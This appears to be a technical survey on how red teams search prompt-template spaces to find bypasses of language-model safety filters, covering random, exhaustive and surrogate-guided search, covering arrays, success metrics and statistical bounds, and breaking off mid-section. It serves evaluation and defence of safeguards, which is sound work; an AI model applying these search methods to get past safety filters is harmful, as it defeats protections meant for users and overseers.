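# Surrogate-guided, exhaustive and sampled search in red-teaming language model safety filters

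## Safety filters, template spaces and what counts as a bypass

Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red teams mostly look for prompts that draw out content the developer has tried to prevent. Developers defend against these prompts by training the model to refuse them and by adding safety filters. A safety filter is a classifier or rule, separate from the model, that blocks prompts or responses it scores as harmful. A bypass is a prompt that gets past the safeguards being tested and produces the harmful content they are meant to stop.

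A red team cannot try every prompt, so its results depend on how it chooses which ones to try. They also depend on what it counts as a bypass, and published studies differ a great deal on both.

### Where filters sit

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* uses the term "misuse safeguards" for all the technical measures that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides these measures into classes in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). It puts refusal training, such as fine-tuning on examples of refusals, in one class and detection and intervention measures in another. The latter are content filters, classifiers, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

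A refusal is text written by the model, whereas a filter computes a score and blocks text when the score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one small filter that reads the text together with a list of labels, including fourteen kinds of harm. It computes a score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. If any kind of harm has a probability of 0.5 or more, the filter classifies the whole prompt as unsafe. Raising this threshold lets more prompts through, while lowering it makes the filter start to block innocent questions. The same filter can check a prompt before the model answers or a response afterwards, and it classifies whether the model refused separately from whether the response is safe.

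Filters can run before the model, after it, or both. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, list six stages at which a defence can act: training, a guard on the input, changes to the input, intervention during generation, revision of the output, and a guard on the output.

A test of the whole system measures the combined effect of the input filter, the model's refusals and the output filter. Suppose a team sends 100 harmful prompts. The input filter blocks 80, the model refuses 15 of the remaining 20, and the output filter stops three of the last five. The system fails on 2% of the prompts, although the input filter missed 20%. An outside tester usually sees only the 2%. If the developer later switches to a model that refuses less often, that rate can rise sharply with no change to either filter.

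Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured the parts separately, with 417 harmful requests, seven models and six filters. By their definition an attack succeeds only if neither the input filter nor the output filter fires and a judge (a classifier or language model that labels responses as harmful or not) finds the final output harmful. Their tables, though, give the judge's success rate without filters and the filters' pass rate side by side, and leave out the share of requests that met both conditions. One attack on the open model Mistral-7B succeeded on 98% of requests according to the judge, while 13% got past one of the filters. Simple arithmetic puts the share that did both between 11% and 13%. For another attack, on GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 5% and the pass rate 26%, so at least 21 of those 26 points were prompts that slipped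 past the filter and got nothing harmful in return. (Some other rows cannot be right as printed. In one, the input filter catches 57% of the prompts and yet 50% pass both filters.)

Xin and colleagues also conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. This is weaker than it sounds, because one of the six filters also flagged all of the harmless control prompts. OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, supports the claim better because it caught most of the attacks and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. A bypass rate means little without the filter's false-alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares filters only after calibrating each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges.

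### Templates and enumerated spaces

A prompt template is a fixed wording with slots that the tester fills to make a test prompt. A harmless template might ask for a text and have five slots, for its length, genre, topic, audience and tone. With ten values for each slot, the template yields 10⁵ = 100,000 prompts. Adding a sixth slot with ten values would raise the total to a million, and adding an eleventh value to each of the original five slots would raise it to 161,051.

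The enumerated space is the finite list of all prompts that result from filling the slots in every permitted way. A team may rule out combinations that make no sense. For example, excluding the pairing of one particular audience with one particular tone removes 1,000 prompts from the list. At one call per second, testing the full 100,000 prompts would take nearly 28 hours, or fifty times as long if the team combines each prompt with 50 different test requests.

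Because the list has a known size, a team can measure how much of it has been tested. Testing 30,000 of the 100,000 prompts covers 30% of the space. If the team tests them all without a bypass, it can say that no prompt on the list got through when tried. If it tests a random sample instead, the bypass rate in the sample estimates the rate for the whole list, which anyone can inspect. In free-form generation, another language model writes the test prompts and the set of possible prompts is unbounded, so the team can't tell what share of it 10,000 attempts cover. The success rate then reflects the generator as much as the system under test.

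In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that every success rate should estimate a quantity the researchers have defined beforehand, including the distribution from which the harmful requests come. Drawing at random from an enumerated space meets this requirement for the prompts with almost no extra work.

Testing every prompt on the list doesn't show how a filter handles prompts outside it. A filter could block all 100,000 and still miss a light rewording of the template. The choice of slot values also limits what the test can find. Even within the list, trying each prompt once may not find every bypass, because most deployed models answer with some randomness and a prompt that failed once may succeed on another try.

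### Three ways to search, and two reasons to

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, treats automatic red-teaming as a search problem. Each method has a state space (the prompts it could reach), a search goal (what it is meant to find) and a search operation (how it gets to the next prompt). With a template, the state space is the list of prompts the template can produce, but the search goal and operation still have to be chosen.

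In sampled red-teaming the team draws prompts at random and pays no attention to earlier results when it draws the next. In exhaustive search it tests everything on the list. In surrogate-guided search it tests a first batch, records which prompts got through, and fits a cheap statistical model, the surrogate, to those results, with the slot values as inputs. The surrogate then ranks the untested prompts, the team tests those at the top, and the new results go into the next fit. If prompts in a certain tone got through unusually often in the first batch, other prompts in that tone move up the ranking. (Luo and Han use "surrogate" for something else, a stand-in language model on which an attacker develops prompts before sending them to the real target.)

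All three methods work within a query budget, the number of times the team may call the system under test. Exhaustive search needs a budget at least as large as the list. The other two methods can stop at any point, and how much they find by then depends on chance.

Some red teams want to know how often a system fails, while others want to find as many distinct failures as they can so that someone can repair them. Chouldechova and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between red-teaming that produces measurements and red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where even one good example is useful. A decision about release relies on the measurements. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers an example safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, and it is hard to see how such an argument could rest on a collection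 of failures without a failure rate.

The two aims need different kinds of search. If 1,000 random draws from the list produce 20 bypasses, the team can report a failure rate of about 2%, subject to sampling error. If a surrogate picks another 1,000 prompts and 200 of them get through, the lift, meaning the success rate among the picked prompts divided by the rate under random picking, is ten. That should help a team that wants material for repairs. But 20% is not the system's failure rate, and if all 200 bypasses share one slot value, they could come from a single gap in the filter.

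### What studies count as success

Between a prompt that no filter stopped and real help for a wrongdoer there are several steps, and a test can stop at any of them:

1. Not blocked: no filter stopped the prompt or the response.
2. Not refused: the model did not decline.
3. Harmful content delivered: the response contains the harmful thing that the prompt asked for.
4. Correct and useful: the content is accurate and complete enough to help someone do harm.

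A bypass, as defined above, needs the third step. The GPT-4o figures from Xin and colleagues show how large the gap between the first and third steps can be. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between the second and third with a model that agrees to a request for bomb-making instructions and then supplies a recipe for sauce. A test that looks only for refusals counts this as a success.

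The third step also assumes that the original request was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts that a well-known benchmark lists under forbidden political activities and found that complying would clearly violate the provider's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly fine for two. High success rates on such prompts are weak evidence about a model's safety.

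Few tests reach the fourth step, which is resource-intensive. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that harmful content alone is not enough, and compares each response with a reference answer to check its quality and correctness. Human readers also find this step difficult. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who programs can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Their written criterion depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, steps toward the goal are enough even if they would not work, but fake news must be capable of causing harm, which excludes obvious jokes.

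Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Fourteen match responses against a list of refusal phrases, 39 use a classifier, 35 use a language model as judge and 13 use human annotators, with many papers combining several of these. Only five develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. The team also ran eight of the field's evaluators on the same responses from two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one attack. Success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable under one evaluator (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that did not survive correction for multiple tests) and Llama-3 much more vulnerable under another (7.7% against 3.5%), while the human labels showed hardly any difference. The test covered only two models and one attack, with one human annotator, so the gaps may differ in size in other settings. But it shows that success rates from different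 papers need not measure the same thing.

The number of tries each request gets is a second source of trouble, unrelated to harm. The attack success rate is, loosely, the share of tests that the judge counts as successful, and Luo and Han define three versions of it. One averages over all attempts, another counts a request as a success if any of several repeated attempts succeeds, and the third does so if any variant of the attack succeeds. In their results, averaged across six models, 22.7% of plain harmful requests with no attack applied succeeded when each had 5 tries, and 36.8% succeeded when each had 80. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of 89% against 31% in which the higher figure used the best of 392 responses per request and the lower figure used a single response. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of working at least once in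 392 tries.

### Four scores that stand in for a bypass

Properly confirming a bypass takes a person with the right expertise, which is too slow for a search over thousands of prompts. The search instead uses proxy scores, which are automatic scores that stand in for a confirmed bypass. Four kinds are in use, and they are easy to confuse because each gives a prompt a number or a yes/no.

The surrogate's prediction takes the fewest resources because it needs no call to the system, but it only estimates the result of a test that nobody has run. The surrogate also reproduces errors in its training data. If it is trained on a judge's verdicts, for example, it learns to predict the judge's wrong verdicts too.

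A filter's score shows how close a prompt came to the blocking threshold, which is relevant only to the first step of the chain. Outsiders can seldom see the deployed filter's score, so they may use a public filter as a stand-in. This works only to the extent that the two filters agree, and filters can disagree widely. Xin and colleagues tried six filters against the Mistral-7B attack with the 98% success rate, and the share of cases that got past both input and output checks ranged from 0% to 57% depending on the filter.

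Evaluators normally check for refusals by string matching. The version that Wan and colleagues tested looks for 37 phrases and counts any response without them as a success, including the sauce recipe. It also counts a fully compliant response as a refusal if the response contains "never" or "is not", which are both on the list.

The judge's verdict comes closest to the third step, because the judge normally checks the response against the request. The verdict still depends on the instructions and cutoff that the researchers chose. Using the same set of harm scores on a scale from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the choice of evaluator also changes how much protection a defence appears to give. Judges vary in how often they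 agree with human readers.

In a guided search, these scores depend on one another. The surrogate may be predicting a judge's verdict on responses to prompts that a stand-in filter let through, so an error in the surrogate, the judge or the stand-in filter can put a prompt at the top of the ranking.

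## Probability theory of random, exhaustive and guided search

Set the errors of judges and other proxy scores aside for now, and suppose that a team recognises every bypass it hits. How much it finds then depends on counting and luck. Take the template with five slots and ten values per slot, whose enumerated space has N = 100,000 prompts. Let K = 20 of them be bypasses, and give the team a query budget of n = 2,000. The team doesn't know K, but fixing it makes it possible to work out what each kind of search would return. (Real judges also raise false alarms, which could easily outnumber the finds when bypasses are this rare.)

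### Two thousand queries

Suppose first that a bypass works every time. A random draw of 2,000 different prompts covers 2% of the list, so the team expects to find nK/N = 0.4 bypasses. Each bypass has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.98²⁰ = 67%, and the chance of finding at least one is about 33%. If three teams ran this test on the same system, typically two would report a clean result and one would report a vulnerability.

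If a surrogate ranks the prompts with an assumed lift of 2.5 at this budget, the top 2,000 contain 1.0 bypass on average. (Repeated-sampling studies have measured real lifts.) If each of the 20 bypasses has an independent 5% chance of being in the top 2,000, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

A ranking tends to place similar prompts next to each other, so it may find bypasses in bunches rather than separately. In the extreme case, a search would find all 20 bypasses 5% of the time and none the other 95%, even though the average would still be 1.0 find and the lift would still be 2.5.

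Exhaustive search finds all 20 bypasses with 100,000 queries, fifty times the budget. This is 5,000 queries per bypass, exactly the average under random sampling, so testing the whole list removes chance from the result but is no more efficient.

### When a bypass works only some of the time

Most models answer with some randomness. If each of the 20 bypasses works with probability 0.3 per try, independently, one full pass through the list finds only 6 of them on average. The probability that a given bypass is missed in all five of five passes is 0.7⁵ = 0.168, so five passes, or 500,000 queries, find about 16.6 on average. They have only about a 2.5% chance of finding all 20. The expected number of finds first exceeds 19 after the ninth pass, at 900,000 queries.

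| Search | Queries | Expected finds if every try works | Expected finds at 0.3 per try | Chance of at least one find at 0.3 per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Ranking with lift 2.5 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 26% |
| One full pass | 100,000 | 20 | 6 | over 99% |
| Five full passes | 500,000 | 20 | 16.6 | over 99% |

A team that tests all 100,000 prompts once therefore sees only one of the many responses the model could give to each. The figure of 0.3 is also fairly generous. If each bypass worked once in a hundred tries, the team could expect to find only about one of the 20 in five full passes.

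Repeating prompts the team knows nothing about still makes little sense on a small budget. Trying 2,000 different prompts once each yields 0.12 finds on average, while trying 400 prompts five times each yields 0.067. Repeats become worthwhile when the team has some reason to suspect a particular prompt or wants to know how reliably a bypass works.

### What a clean test proves

Most random tests in this example find nothing, so the team needs to know what it may conclude from zero failures. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that n calls are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists exact values: 29 clean trials put the bound below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%.

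Two thousand clean tests give an upper bound of 0.15%, or about 150 bypasses on a list that has 20. The team would need about 15,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 20. If the 20 bypasses always work, the team would run 15,000 tests without a hit only about one time in twenty.

This bound still holds when responses are random, because p is the failure rate per call and already includes that randomness. In this respect, a random sample supports a clearer statement than a full pass does.

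A series of tests without a failure can be good evidence against common failures but nearly worthless as evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026) calculates this for AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A system with a true harm rate of 1% would complete 520 independent tests without a failure only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it would do so 59% of the time.

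Kaur also warns that prompts from shared templates tend to succeed or fail together. Simple random draws from the whole list avoid this problem, at least for claims about that list. But suppose the team picks 80 groups of similar prompts and tests 25 in each. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 3.4, so the 2,000 tests are worth about 588 and the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.5%. (Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and recommends a model of the dependence itself.)

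Stopping rules can also invalidate the bound. If a team repairs each failure, restarts its count, and stops at the first clean run of 2,000 tests, it will eventually get such a run even if the repairs did nothing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for this kind of testing in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. It limits the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure, and it remains valid no matter when the team stops.

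A test of the procedure on records of coding agents drew sessions at random and needed 3,045 of them on average to certify that this probability was below 10%. When the procedure used a cheap, imperfect labeller and checked only some of its labels, it needed 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. Without these checks the bound fails, because a labeller that misses failures makes a system appear to fail less often than it does.

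### Why a guided search can't borrow the bound

The 3/n bound assumes that every test has the same chance p of finding a failure, which random drawing ensures. When a surrogate chooses the tests, that chance depends on which tests it chooses, so the bound no longer applies to the failure rate of the whole list.

Suppose the surrogate directs the search to prompts in one tone, which 10,000 of the prompts share, and the team tests 2,000 of these without finding a bypass. The result would have been the same if the other 90,000 prompts contained 1,000 bypasses. Finding no bypasses with a very good surrogate would be stronger evidence than finding none in a random sample, because the team would have tested the prompts most likely to bypass the filter. But the team would have to know that the surrogate was good, which it can't learn from a search that finds no bypasses.

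A team can combine guided search with random sampling if it plans to do so beforehand. In Li and colleagues' method, the choice of tests can depend on earlier results, provided that the team knows each prompt's probability of selection and none of these probabilities is too small. If a prompt was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be under random sampling, a failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure.

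At each step, the team could, for example, pick at random from the whole list with probability one half and otherwise follow the surrogate. Every prompt then has at least half the chance of selection it would have under purely random sampling, so no failure is weighted more than double. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly what the 1,000 or so random draws would have supported alone. If the team instead always takes the surrogate's top-ranked prompt, most prompts have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

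Kaur suggests counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the response to the last. A single trial can still be informative. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is strong go up by a factor of nine. If it would instead succeed against 85% of strong systems, the factor is only 1.5. These percentages are invented, and a team that wanted real ones would have to run the campaign against systems whose weaknesses it already knew. It seems reasonable to ask this of anyone who cites a failed campaign as evidence of safety.

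### How a surrogate chooses the next test

Bayesian optimisation is the standard version of the loop of fitting, ranking, testing and refitting. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies it to red-teaming, with randomly chosen prompts as the first batch. The surrogate predicts a score for each untested prompt and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A prompt with a middling predicted score may be a better choice than one with a slightly higher score if its prediction is much less certain. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one number for each prompt.

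#### The Gaussian process

Lee and colleagues use a Gaussian process as their surrogate. It treats the unknown scores of all prompts as one joint normal distribution. Before any test, each prompt has a mean μ and a variance, and each pair of prompts has a covariance Σ, which is high when the two are similar. Each test result then shifts the predictions for similar prompts. If the tested prompts X have scores y, the prediction for an untested prompt x is again normal, with

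mean = μ(x) + Σ(x,X) Σ(X,X)⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

variance = Σ(x,x) − Σ(x,X) Σ(X,X)⁻¹ Σ(X,x).

This updated distribution is the posterior. In a small example with four abstract items, A to D, every item has mean 0 and variance 1 before testing. Item A has a covariance of 0.8 with B, 0.1 with C and 0.99 with D. The team tests A and gets a score of 1.0.

- B now has mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6.
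- C hardly changes, with mean 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.995.
- D is nearly a copy of A, with mean 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

These calculations assume that repeating A would give exactly 1.0 again. If scores vary randomly between tries, the formulas add the variance of that noise to Σ(X,X). With a noise variance of 1, the same result for A would raise B's mean only to 0.4 and reduce its variance only to 0.68. A surrogate therefore learns more slowly about a system whose responses are random.

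Lee and colleagues use a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, such that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and calculate the covariances from the distances between these lists. For prompts built from a template, the slot values could replace these numbers. The computation needed to invert the covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of results, so Lee and colleagues fit the model to a subset of the results and test the prompts in batches.

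#### Expected improvement

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new test would beat the best score so far, counting any result below that score as zero. If f⁺ is the best score so far and f(x) is the unknown score of a new test x, the expected improvement is E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)]. If the prediction for f(x) is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals (m − f⁺)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − f⁺)/s, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.

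The best score in the example is A's 1.0, which gives an expected improvement of 0.15 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D. The near-copy D has the highest predicted score but the lowest expected improvement, because it can score only slightly higher than A.

That is sensible for someone who wants one best item, but a red team usually wants many bypasses. Lee and colleagues therefore cap earlier scores at 0 when they set the reference point f⁺, because their scores run from −1 to 1 and anything above 0 counts as a failure of the system. Using f⁺ = 0 for the four items gives 0.99 for D, 0.83 for B and 0.45 for C. D now comes first, but a search that followed this ranking would collect near-copies of what it already had. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for prompts whose wording resembles earlier finds.

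#### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, the team draws one random set of scores from the posterior and tests the item with the highest score. Suppose only B and C are left, and they are related only through their covariance with A. One draw might give B 0.5 and C 1.2, so the team would test C. Over many draws, B scores higher about 73% of the time and C about 27%. The uncertain item therefore gets a fair number of tests without an explicit formula for the value of exploring.

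Since the choice is random, the team can estimate every prompt's probability of selection by repeating the draw on a computer, which uses no queries. The weighting of Li and colleagues requires these probabilities. Some will be close to zero, however, so the team would still have to mix in random picks from the whole list.

### When guidance fails

Surrogate-guided search outperforms random sampling only if similar prompts tend to give similar results. If the 20 bypasses are scattered at random over the 100,000 prompts, the results so far contain no information about where the next bypass is. The surrogate will still rank the prompts, but its top 2,000 will contain 0.4 bypasses on average, the same as a random draw of 2,000.

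David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general form of this in the 1990s, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Any two search methods that never test the same item twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning results to the items on a list, by any measure based on the results they produce. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that, for a narrower set of equally likely problems, this holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the results of any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. The set of problems with twenty bypasses anywhere on the list meets that condition, but the set with twenty bypasses that share two slot values doesn't, because shuffling can scatter them.

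The standard objection, which *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) discusses, is that real problems are a tiny part of all possible problems and most of the rest are too unnatural ever to arise. This seems right for safety filters, which are trained to treat similar texts alike, but it doesn't settle which search to use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, insists that a search beats random choice only to the extent that it fits the problems it is used on. Real problems therefore need to have the particular kind of structure that the search exploits.

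A team can check this cheaply by setting aside some of its random results and seeing whether the surrogate predicts them better than chance. (Wolpert shows that even this check has no guarantee without assumptions about the world, though he can't imagine a scientist who would rather pick the method that predicts worst.)

Structure can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If the 20 bypasses are scattered and always work, a random search for all of them takes about 95,000 queries on average. Suppose instead that all 20 share the same audience and the same tone. Once the team has found one, it can test the 8,145 other prompts that match it in at least two slots, which include the remaining 19 bypasses. The whole search, including finding the first bypass, takes about 13,000 queries on average.

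An isolated bypass is hard to predict, and a surrogate-guided search can take longer to find it than a random search would. In the template, each prompt has 45 neighbours that differ from it in one slot. If the team tests several of the bypass's neighbours and they all fail, the surrogate lowers its prediction for the bypass. This moves the bypass down the ranking, so the team tests it later.

#### The cold start

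Even when bypasses cluster, a surrogate that learns only from yes/no results needs one success before it can look for similar prompts. Igel and Toussaint show that when K of N items are successes and the search has no information about where they are, the first success takes (N + 1)/(K + 1) queries on average. In a random ordering, the 20 bypasses split the remaining prompts into 21 stretches of equal average length, and the search has to get through the first. For the example, the average is 100,001/21, or about 4,762 queries. If each bypass works only 30% of the time, and the team draws each prompt afresh from the whole list, the average rises to about 16,700.

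If a team spends the first 500 of its 2,000 queries on random prompts, it has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, even if bypasses always work. A surrogate fitted to those failures can lower its predictions for nearby prompts, which spreads the next tests over the rest of the list, but it can't identify a promising region. The lift of 2.5 in the worked example must therefore depend on information from another source.

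Before the search has found any successes, the surrogate could learn from the results of an earlier version of the system. It can also learn from near misses if responses receive a graded score instead of a yes/no. Lee and colleagues also give their surrogate a lightweight classifier's score for the prompt itself, which needs no call to the target. Across four collections of prompts, the correlation between this score and the score of the eventual response ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. That is weak, but much more useful than having no information before the first success. However, a search guided by near misses moves toward higher scores whether or not there are real bypasses there.

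### Covering arrays

When a list is too long to test in full, software testers can construct a covering array of strength t instead of sampling or predicting. This is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t slots. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with two settings of three values each and two settings of two values each. One constraint leaves 34 valid configurations, and nine of them are enough to include every valid pair of values.

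The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of settings. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives six tests that cover every pair of switch positions among ten on/off switches, which have 1,024 combinations. By the formula it cites, eight tests are enough for 35 switches, which have over 34 billion combinations. So few tests are enough because each one covers many pairs. Finding the smallest set of tests becomes computationally hard as soon as some pairs are forbidden, so testers mostly rely on programs that find small sets but not always the smallest.

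The five-slot template has 1,000 pairs of values, and each prompt contains ten of them. An array of strength 2 therefore needs at least 100 prompts, and in practice somewhat more. If an array had 150 prompts, it would cover every pair, while a random sample of the same size would miss about 220. The minimum rises to 1,000 prompts for strength 3 and 10,000 for strength 4, and an array of strength 5 is the full list of prompts.

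If some combination of t values always produces a bypass, whatever the other slots contain, at least one test in the array is guaranteed to reveal it. Software faults are often of this kind. Qin and colleagues cite fault reports in which testing all pairs would have caught more than 70% of faults and testing all triples about 90%. In another study, catching nearly all faults required testing combinations of six. These percentages may not carry over to filters, because a filter computes its score from the whole text, while a bug in an ordinary program often depends on two or three conditions in the code.

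In the worked example, an array of strength 2 is not guaranteed to find a bypass. If some pair of values always worked, there would be at least 1,000 bypasses, and if some triple did, at least 100, but there are only 20. At best, those 20 are two combinations of four values, with ten prompts each. An array of strength 4 would then be certain to hit both, but it needs at least 10,000 queries. For comparison, 10,000 random prompts have an 88% chance of hitting at least one bypass. Covering arrays are good at finding broad weaknesses with few queries, but the example has only narrow ones.

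Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, use covering arrays to test simulated self-driving cars. They point out the same limit, that a fault may depend on more than t parameters, and say testers therefore usually add other methods such as random tests.

The guarantee can also break when one value in a slot always triggers the filter. Every test that contains that value fails, so any pair that the array includes only in those tests goes unexamined. Once the team notices such a value, it can exclude it and build a new array for the rest.

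When responses are random, the array's already limited guarantee becomes a probability. If a pair of values produces a bypass on 30% of tries and the array includes the pair once, a single run has a 30% chance of finding it. Nine runs raise this to 96%. At 150 prompts per run, they take 1,350 queries, compared with 900,000 for nine passes through the full list. But the 96% applies to one weak pair. If there were ten, each covered by a separate test, the chance of finding them all in nine runs would be about 66%. A team planning repeated runs would do better to build a different array each time, so that each pair appears alongside new values in the other slots.

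A covering array could also serve as the first batch for a surrogate, since it contains every pair of values at least once. But it is not a random sample, so finding no failures in 150 array prompts does not show that the failure rate is below 3/150, or 2%.

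## Experiments that test every configuration in a small space

Researchers seldom test a complete list of prompts against a language model, and the lists they do complete are usually short. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested two published families of attack. Each family has two settings, and a configuration is one choice of value for both. One family has 9 configurations (3 × 3) and the other has 36 (6 × 6).

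The team ran every configuration once on each of 100 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and judged the responses with a classifier made for that benchmark. The targets were open models with at most eight billion parameters. These models had no separate safety filter, so the results concern refusals the models learned in training.

### Best, mean and union

Papers on attacks often report the success rate of the best configuration. Maple and colleagues recommend also reporting two other figures. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one tested configuration succeeds. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is (best − mean) / best, where the mean is the average success rate over all tested configurations. VSM is 0 if all configurations do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works.

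| Configurations | Target | Best | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| 9 | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| 36 | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.94% | 0.803 | 100% |
| 36 | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.08% | 0.864 | 85% |
| 36 | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.69% | 0.842 | 43% |

(For the family of nine, the union figures cover only three configurations that share one value of one setting. The union over all nine could be higher.)

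On Mistral-7B, the best of the 36 configurations succeeded on 81 of the 100 requests. This figure overstates what someone would achieve by picking a configuration at random, which would succeed on about 16 requests on average. It also understates what someone would achieve by trying all 36, which would succeed on all 100. If a developer fixed only the failures that the best configuration exposed, other configurations would still succeed on at least 19 requests.

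Maple and colleagues agree that the highest success rate correctly describes the strongest single configuration, but they note that an attacker can try several, so it isn't the only rate that matters. They also point out that a family with a higher best rate can have a lower mean rate. For example, two families with best rates of 80% and 50% and VSMs of 0.8 and 0.2 have mean rates of 16% and 40%.

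A family's VSM depends heavily on which configurations are in the grid, though, and adding ones that never succeed can raise it. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Without them, the VSM would fall from 0.84 to 0.52, while union coverage would stay at 43%.

Chance also raises the VSM. If all 36 configurations had the same true success rate of 17%, the highest measured rate would still be about 25% with 100 requests each, which gives a VSM of about 0.3.

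### Different configurations or just more tries?

Union coverage cannot fall as configurations are added, and some of the increase would happen even if all 36 were identical, because each one adds another try. In Luo and Han's tests, extra tries alone raised the success of plain requests. Judge errors also accumulate with more tries, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of responses, independently each time, would wrongly flag at least one of 36 responses for about 30% of requests.

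Running one configuration as many times as there are configurations, with the same requests, judge and decoding settings, would separate the effect of repetition from real complementarity. On Llama-3.1-8B, this would mean running the 17% configuration 36 times on each request and comparing the share of requests that succeed at least once with the 43% reached by all 36 configurations together. If the repeats reached only 20% of requests, most of the gain would come from differences between configurations. If they reached 43%, repetition alone would account for the gain.

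The 17% could come from 17 requests that succeed every time, in which case repeats would add nothing, or from a 17% chance on every request, in which case 36 tries would succeed at least once on almost all of them. Maple and colleagues ran each configuration only once per request, and they don't report the decoding settings, which affect how much a model's responses vary between runs.

Their tables allow a partial check. If each configuration had its measured success rate on every request, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on about 64% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The actual figure is 43%, so the successes cluster on the same requests.

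All of the successes come from two groups of six configurations, and the configurations within a group share a value of one setting. One group succeeded on 16 requests and the other on 31, with only four in common. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about five, whereas most of the 16 should be among the 31 if the groups were just repeated chances at the same weak requests. Changing that setting therefore seems to expose different requests, although the numbers are small.

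Random judge errors are also unlikely to explain the 43%. The judge flagged none of the 2,400 responses from the 24 configurations that never succeeded, so it can't be flagging 1% of all responses at random. It could still misclassify the particular kind of text that the other twelve configurations produce.

The evidence from the family of nine is weaker. On Mistral-7B, the three configurations that together reached 88% had individual success rates of 53%, 55% and 69%. Independent tries at those rates would reach 93%. The measured union is below that figure, whereas one clearly above it would have been good evidence of complementarity even without repeated runs. If every request had the same 69% chance of success under the best configuration, running that configuration twice would reach 90%.

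### Pairs of prompt transformations

Another question for a search over combinations is whether two changes that each help a little help more together. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Jailbreaking* by applying every ordered pair of twelve simple prompt transformations (12 × 11 = 132) to each of the 520 requests in AdvBench, for a total of 68,640 combinations per target. The targets were DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all of which are well behind current systems.

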